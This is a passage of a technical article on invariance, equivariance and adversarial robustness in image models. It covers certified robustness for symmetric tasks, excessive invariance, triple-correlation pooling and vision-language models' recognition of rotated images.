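Blurring therefore makes the network less sensitive to fine patterns as well as to shifts. The reduced sensitivity to fine patterns protects against the attack, and invariance obtained in another way need not provide this protection. The protection is partial, because blurring does not remove a uniform change, so an attacker can add ε to every pixel instead. Adding ε to every pixel is also the most effective attack on the shift-invariant linear classifier of the dots.

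### Isolating the effect of invariance

These results are compatible if invariance can increase robustness in some cases and decrease it in others. Making a classifier invariant adds transformed images that it must label correctly, which can bring the classes closer together, as in the dot example. Invariance can also make the classifier discard details that an attacker would otherwise exploit, as the CNN may have done with the waves. Which effect is larger would depend on the data and on how the designer obtains the invariance. This account fits the experiments by Singla and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the scores in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, which may reflect weak attacks.

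A cleaner experiment would change the invariance and as little else as possible. Adaptive polyphase sampling is a good candidate for shifts, because it makes a ResNet exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts without adding weights. An experimenter could train the same ResNet on the same images with and without it, then test both versions with AutoAttack and with an attack designed to change the choice of sampling grid. For rotations, the ordinary and equivariant networks should have similar accuracy on unchanged images. In both cases, the most useful measure would be the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack, so that a loss of ordinary accuracy does not count as a loss of robustness.

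## Matching the symmetry to the task

A model's output should stay the same under a transformation only if the correct answer does. A classifier's "dog" label should not change when the photograph shifts slightly, but a detector's box and a segmentation model's labels should move with the dog. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so the correct label changes, and mirroring a picture changes the answer to "Is the ball on the left?"

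### How the correct answer behaves

The definition of equivariance also works for correct answers. Let y(x) be the correct answer for image x. A task is equivariant to a transformation g if, for every x,

y(gx) = g′y(x),

where g′ depends only on g. For the dog classifier, g′ does nothing. For segmentation, g′ moves the labels. When a picture of an off-centre ball is mirrored, g′ swaps "yes" and "no". A half turn swaps the labels 6 and 9 and leaves 0 and 8 alone, but it turns a 4 into something that is not a digit.

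For some tasks, knowing the old answer and how the image changed isn't enough to determine the new answer. For example, a network might have to say whether a ball is left of the middle of the image. If the ball moves 20 pixels to the right, "yes" becomes "no" if the ball started 10 pixels left of the middle, but stays "yes" if it started 50 pixels left. The network has to keep track of the ball's position until it answers, but global pooling is meant to discard position.

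The right symmetry depends on the task as well as the transformation. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) note that ignoring rotation may be sensible when comparing images of cell nuclei but not handwritten digits, because it would treat a 6 and a 9 as the same. The range of angles also matters, since a 6 tilted by 10 degrees is still a 6. A network trained on digits at every angle, as in one of Kamath and colleagues' experiments, has to give different labels to shapes that can look nearly identical.

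Consistency compares the two outputs directly, so it penalises a model whose output correctly changes. In the table, the segmentation model must mark an object two pixels wide in a row of six. The correct labels change from 0 1 1 0 0 0 to 0 0 1 1 0 0 and agree at four of the six positions.

| Task and transformation | Consistency of a perfect model | Consistency of a model that always gives the same output |
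|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? Small shift | 100% | 100% |
| Mark the object's pixels. Shift by one pixel | 67% of pixels | 100% |
| Is the ball on the left? Mirror image | 0% | 100% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues' stability scores for rotated images have the same problem.

### Robustness for tasks with symmetry

Schuchardt and colleagues correct for this by undoing the expected change before comparing the outputs. Their example is a model that predicts trajectories from drone footage. If the drone turns, the predicted path should turn in the image as well, even if the camera adds some noise. Let x̃ be a slightly perturbed copy of x. The prediction f(x) is robust if

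d(f(x), g′⁻¹f(gx̃)) ≤ τ for every g and every x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here d measures the difference between two outputs, g′⁻¹ undoes the effect that g should have on the output, and τ is the largest acceptable difference.

Suppose a model predicts a path at 20 degrees, noise changes the prediction to 23 degrees, and the image is rotated by 90 degrees. An equivariant model outputs 113 degrees, and undoing the rotation gives 23 degrees, an error of 3 degrees. A model that still outputs 20 degrees is perfectly consistent, but undoing the rotation gives −70 degrees, an error of 90 degrees.

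If the task has no symmetry, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness. If ε is zero, the definition bounds the equivariance error. The transformations g are the task's symmetries rather than the model's, so a model gains nothing from having a symmetry that the task lacks.

The paper's main result concerns a model with exactly the same equivariance as the task. For such a model,

g′⁻¹f(gx̃) = g′⁻¹g′f(x̃) = f(x̃),

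so g disappears from the condition. The prediction is then robust in the new sense if and only if it is robust to ordinary small perturbations. A certificate for one image also covers small perturbations of all its transformed copies. But the ordinary robustness still has to come from somewhere. The shift-invariant linear classifier for white and black dots has the right symmetry and remains fragile because of its small margin.

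Schuchardt and colleagues obtain certificates by randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs, for example by majority vote. They prove conditions under which smoothing preserves equivariance. On 3D objects represented as lists of points, two smoothed networks were over 80% accurate across 40 classes, and their certificates also hold if the points are listed in another order. For models that predict the forces on atoms, the guaranteed limits on how much the predictions can change were 2 to 13 times smaller than the models' average errors. However, these limits cover only position changes of at most 2 femtometres, and a typical chemical bond is about 100,000 femtometres long.

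Much less of this carries over to images. Reordering a list of points or rotating its coordinates loses no information. Whole-pixel cyclic shifts and quarter turns of a square image also only rearrange values, so the result applies to them if the network is exactly equivariant. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that interpolation can break equivariance, and that models without equivariance, such as vision transformers, perform better on some tasks. Crop shifts fit even less well because they have no inverse. The content that left the frame can't be recovered from the cropped image alone. For small camera movements, the method of comparing outputs is useful, but the guarantee does not apply.

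### Changing the content without changing the output

Ordinary robustness also rests on the assumption that no perturbation smaller than ε changes the correct answer. If one does, a model that keeps its answer is wrong. This is excessive invariance, and it can occur with or without a limit on the size of the perturbation.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied excessive invariance without limiting how much an image could change. They built an invertible ImageNet classifier, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the image from that list. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was close to those of VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). They then combined the class scores from one image with all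 the other numbers from a second image, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

For example, suppose a network maps a two-pixel image (a, b) to a + b, which is the class score, and a − b, which the classifier ignores. The image (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the image (0, 5) becomes (5, −5). Combining the first image's class score with the second image's ignored number gives (4, −5), and running the network backwards on this pair produces the image (−0.5, 4.5). This image looks much like the second but has the same class score as the first.

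The same happened on ImageNet, where the combined images looked like the second image but had the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. It is surprising that images with the same scores include fairly natural pictures of other objects, although many images can be expected to share scores because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A gradient search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores, so the effect is not limited to invertible networks.

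Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which trains the class scores to predict the label but does not push the network to use every relevant feature. In their digit experiments, a second classifier trained on the outputs that the original classifier ignored was more accurate than the original. Their alternative loss trains such a second classifier while training the network to make it fail, which pushes information about the class into the scores.

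To test the new loss, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the digit's class, and left it out of the test images. The invertible network's test error was 57.1% with the standard loss and 34.7% with the new one. An ordinary ResNet with the standard loss had an error of 73.8%. The new loss clearly helps, but the network still misclassifies about a third of ordinary digits, so it has not learned to use all their features.

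### Changing the label inside a certified radius

Without a limit on the size of the change, an attack can be trivial, because any image that the model already misclassifies will do. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for changes within the usual norm bounds. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their algorithm searched for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the digit more like it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

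Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Permitted change | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | Not reported |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

In the first row, the successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

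Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a certified network, whose developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People had changed their answers for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that never changed its answer would have agreed with them about as often. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where the change to the image has made that label wrong.

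On the successful examples with few changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people 80% of the time, while five models built to resist pixel changes agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Adversarial training with larger perturbations lowered the agreement further.

The paper also argues that no single radius can be right. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different correct label. Some images further away than ε* still have the original label. For example, moving a digit by one pixel keeps its label but can change many pixel values by the full range. A guarantee with a radius below ε* does not cover the moved digit, and one with a radius above ε* forces a wrong answer on the nearest image with a different label.

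A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together would avoid this dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because it would let us classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The argument shows that a norm bound is a poor definition of robustness, but it does not rule out a classifier that answers correctly in both cases, as people usually do.

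Excessive invariance can go unnoticed because test sets rarely contain the images that would expose it. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features can predict the label. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and still does so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Adding small rotations and translations to adversarial training made the models' labels match people's more often, though still less often than an undefended model's did. Training for an invariance that the task has can therefore reduce excessive invariance.

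The experiments use MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models could withstand such large changes. The problem is probably much smaller for photographs, because changes within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel will rarely alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some defences for CIFAR-10 aim to withstand changes of up to 32/255, which can alter what the image shows.

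*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both at once, but advises against training on one after the other. It also reports that the earlier algorithm often mislabeled its own examples, so the paper uses human labels instead. The mislabeling is consistent with the human study, in which most of the automated changes to every pixel did not change people's answers.

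### What pooling discards

Some excessive invariance is part of a network's design. Global pooling ignores the position of a pattern, but also how the values in a feature map are arranged. The rows 3 1 0 0 and 3 0 1 0 have the same average and maximum, so pooling cannot distinguish them, even though no cyclic shift turns one into the other. Earlier layers can compensate, as the convolution did in the six-pixel example.

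Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace pooling with the triple correlation. For a row r with wraparound, it is

T(a, b) = Σᵢ r(i) r(i + a) r(i + b).

The formula multiplies three values at fixed distances from each other and adds up the products over all starting positions. A cyclic shift only changes the order of the products, so T is invariant. The table gives three values of T for each row.

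| Row | Average | Maximum | T(0, 1) | T(0, 2) | T(0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Shifted by one: 0 3 1 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Different pattern: 3 0 1 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Mirror image of the first: 3 0 0 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Products of two values cannot distinguish the first row from its mirror image, because r(i) r(i + a) has the same sum in both. The triple correlation uses products of three values and is complete, meaning two rows have the same T only if one is a shifted copy of the other. The proof requires every wave in the row's frequency decomposition to have nonzero strength. Sanborn and Miolane argue that real, noisy images practically always meet this condition.

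Researchers tested the triple correlation on rotations and reflections, not shifts. On digits and 3D objects, small networks that used it were 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than networks with max pooling and about the same number of parameters. The researchers also adjusted random images until the network produced the same features for them, just before the classifier, as for a given digit. With the triple correlation, every such image turned into the digit itself or a transformed copy. With max pooling, they found unrelated images with matching features for every digit they tried.

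This test shows that the layer keeps the pattern, but not that the classifier after it uses the pattern. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network kept all the information in the image, but its class scores were still excessively invariant. The test also doesn't measure resistance to small pixel changes.

With n transformations, the triple correlation gives n(n + 1)/2 values per filter, while pooling gives one. For all the cyclic shifts of a 7 by 7 feature map, that is 1,225 values. The bispectrum, an equivalent description in terms of frequencies, can be made much smaller. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) proves that a small selection of its values is still complete for several families of transformations, including all those where order does not matter, such as cyclic shifts. For the 24 rotations of a cube, 172 numbers are enough instead of 576 (Mathe, Mataigne and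 colleagues, *bispectrum*, 2026).

Pooling that keeps more information does not always improve accuracy. Mathe and colleagues found that bispectral pooling raised accuracy on 3D scans of organs to 78.5%, from 73.6% with max pooling, but the advantage disappeared with 250 or fewer training examples. On microscope images of tissue, it made no significant difference. They advise against the method if the task's symmetry is unknown, since each version is invariant only to the transformations it was built for.

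### Recognising an object and knowing its pose

A model can recognise an object at every angle and still fail to identify the angle or detect that two pictures are rotated copies of each other. In April 2026, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested whether six vision-language models could detect rotated copies. Each model was given two images and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second image was a rotated copy of either the first image or a different one. The table gives the share of true copies that four of the models recognised. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, and the pictures by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

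| Model | Printed letters | Omniglot characters | Sketches | Photographs | Object named correctly, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.3% | 13.6% | 14.5% | 55.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% | 70.2% | 84.8% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 55.1% | 73.2% | 85.3% | 100% |

Nine people who took a short version of the character test made no mistakes.

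Part of the failure comes from a bias toward answering "no". When Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to choose between two statements instead of answering yes or no, its recognition of rotated printed letters rose from 6% to 81%, and it still rejected every false pair. On Omniglot, however, it accepted 61% of the false pairs in the same format. The change in wording had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's results.

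The study also measured the cosine similarity between the features that each of four visual encoders produced for an image and its rotated copy. The similarity was high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2. The study concludes from this similarity that the language component of Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses an invariance that the encoder retains.

Another of its experiments suggests that the features are closer to equivariant than invariant. A linear classifier that received the features of both images could tell which of nine angles separated them with 78% to 93% accuracy, depending on the encoder (guessing would give 11%). If the features were exactly invariant, the classifier could not have done better than guessing. The features evidently change with the angle in a regular way, and high similarity can hide such changes.

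The language component can learn to use this information. Training only that part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plain descriptions of sketches, without any examples of rotation, raised the model's recognition of rotated sketches from 13% to 82%, and it accepted no false pairs. The encoder's features therefore already contained the information.

Recognising a rotated copy of an image and estimating its angle of rotation require different features. A complete invariant would be ideal for the first task, since it would match for two images if and only if one was a rotated copy of the other, but it would contain no information about the angle. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The gap between their scores on naming objects and on recognising rotated copies still shows that a test of one ability does not measure the other.

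In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models images of short strings and asked what each string would read as after a half turn. A half turn reverses the order of the characters and rotates each one, so 681 becomes 189. Seven of the models read at least 89% of the strings correctly in both orientations when they could see them. Their answers changed correctly with the rotation, although a consistency score would have counted those changes as errors. But no model predicted more than 6.1% of the rotated strings from the original image. Models that received the strings as text had similar difficulty, so the problem is not only visual.
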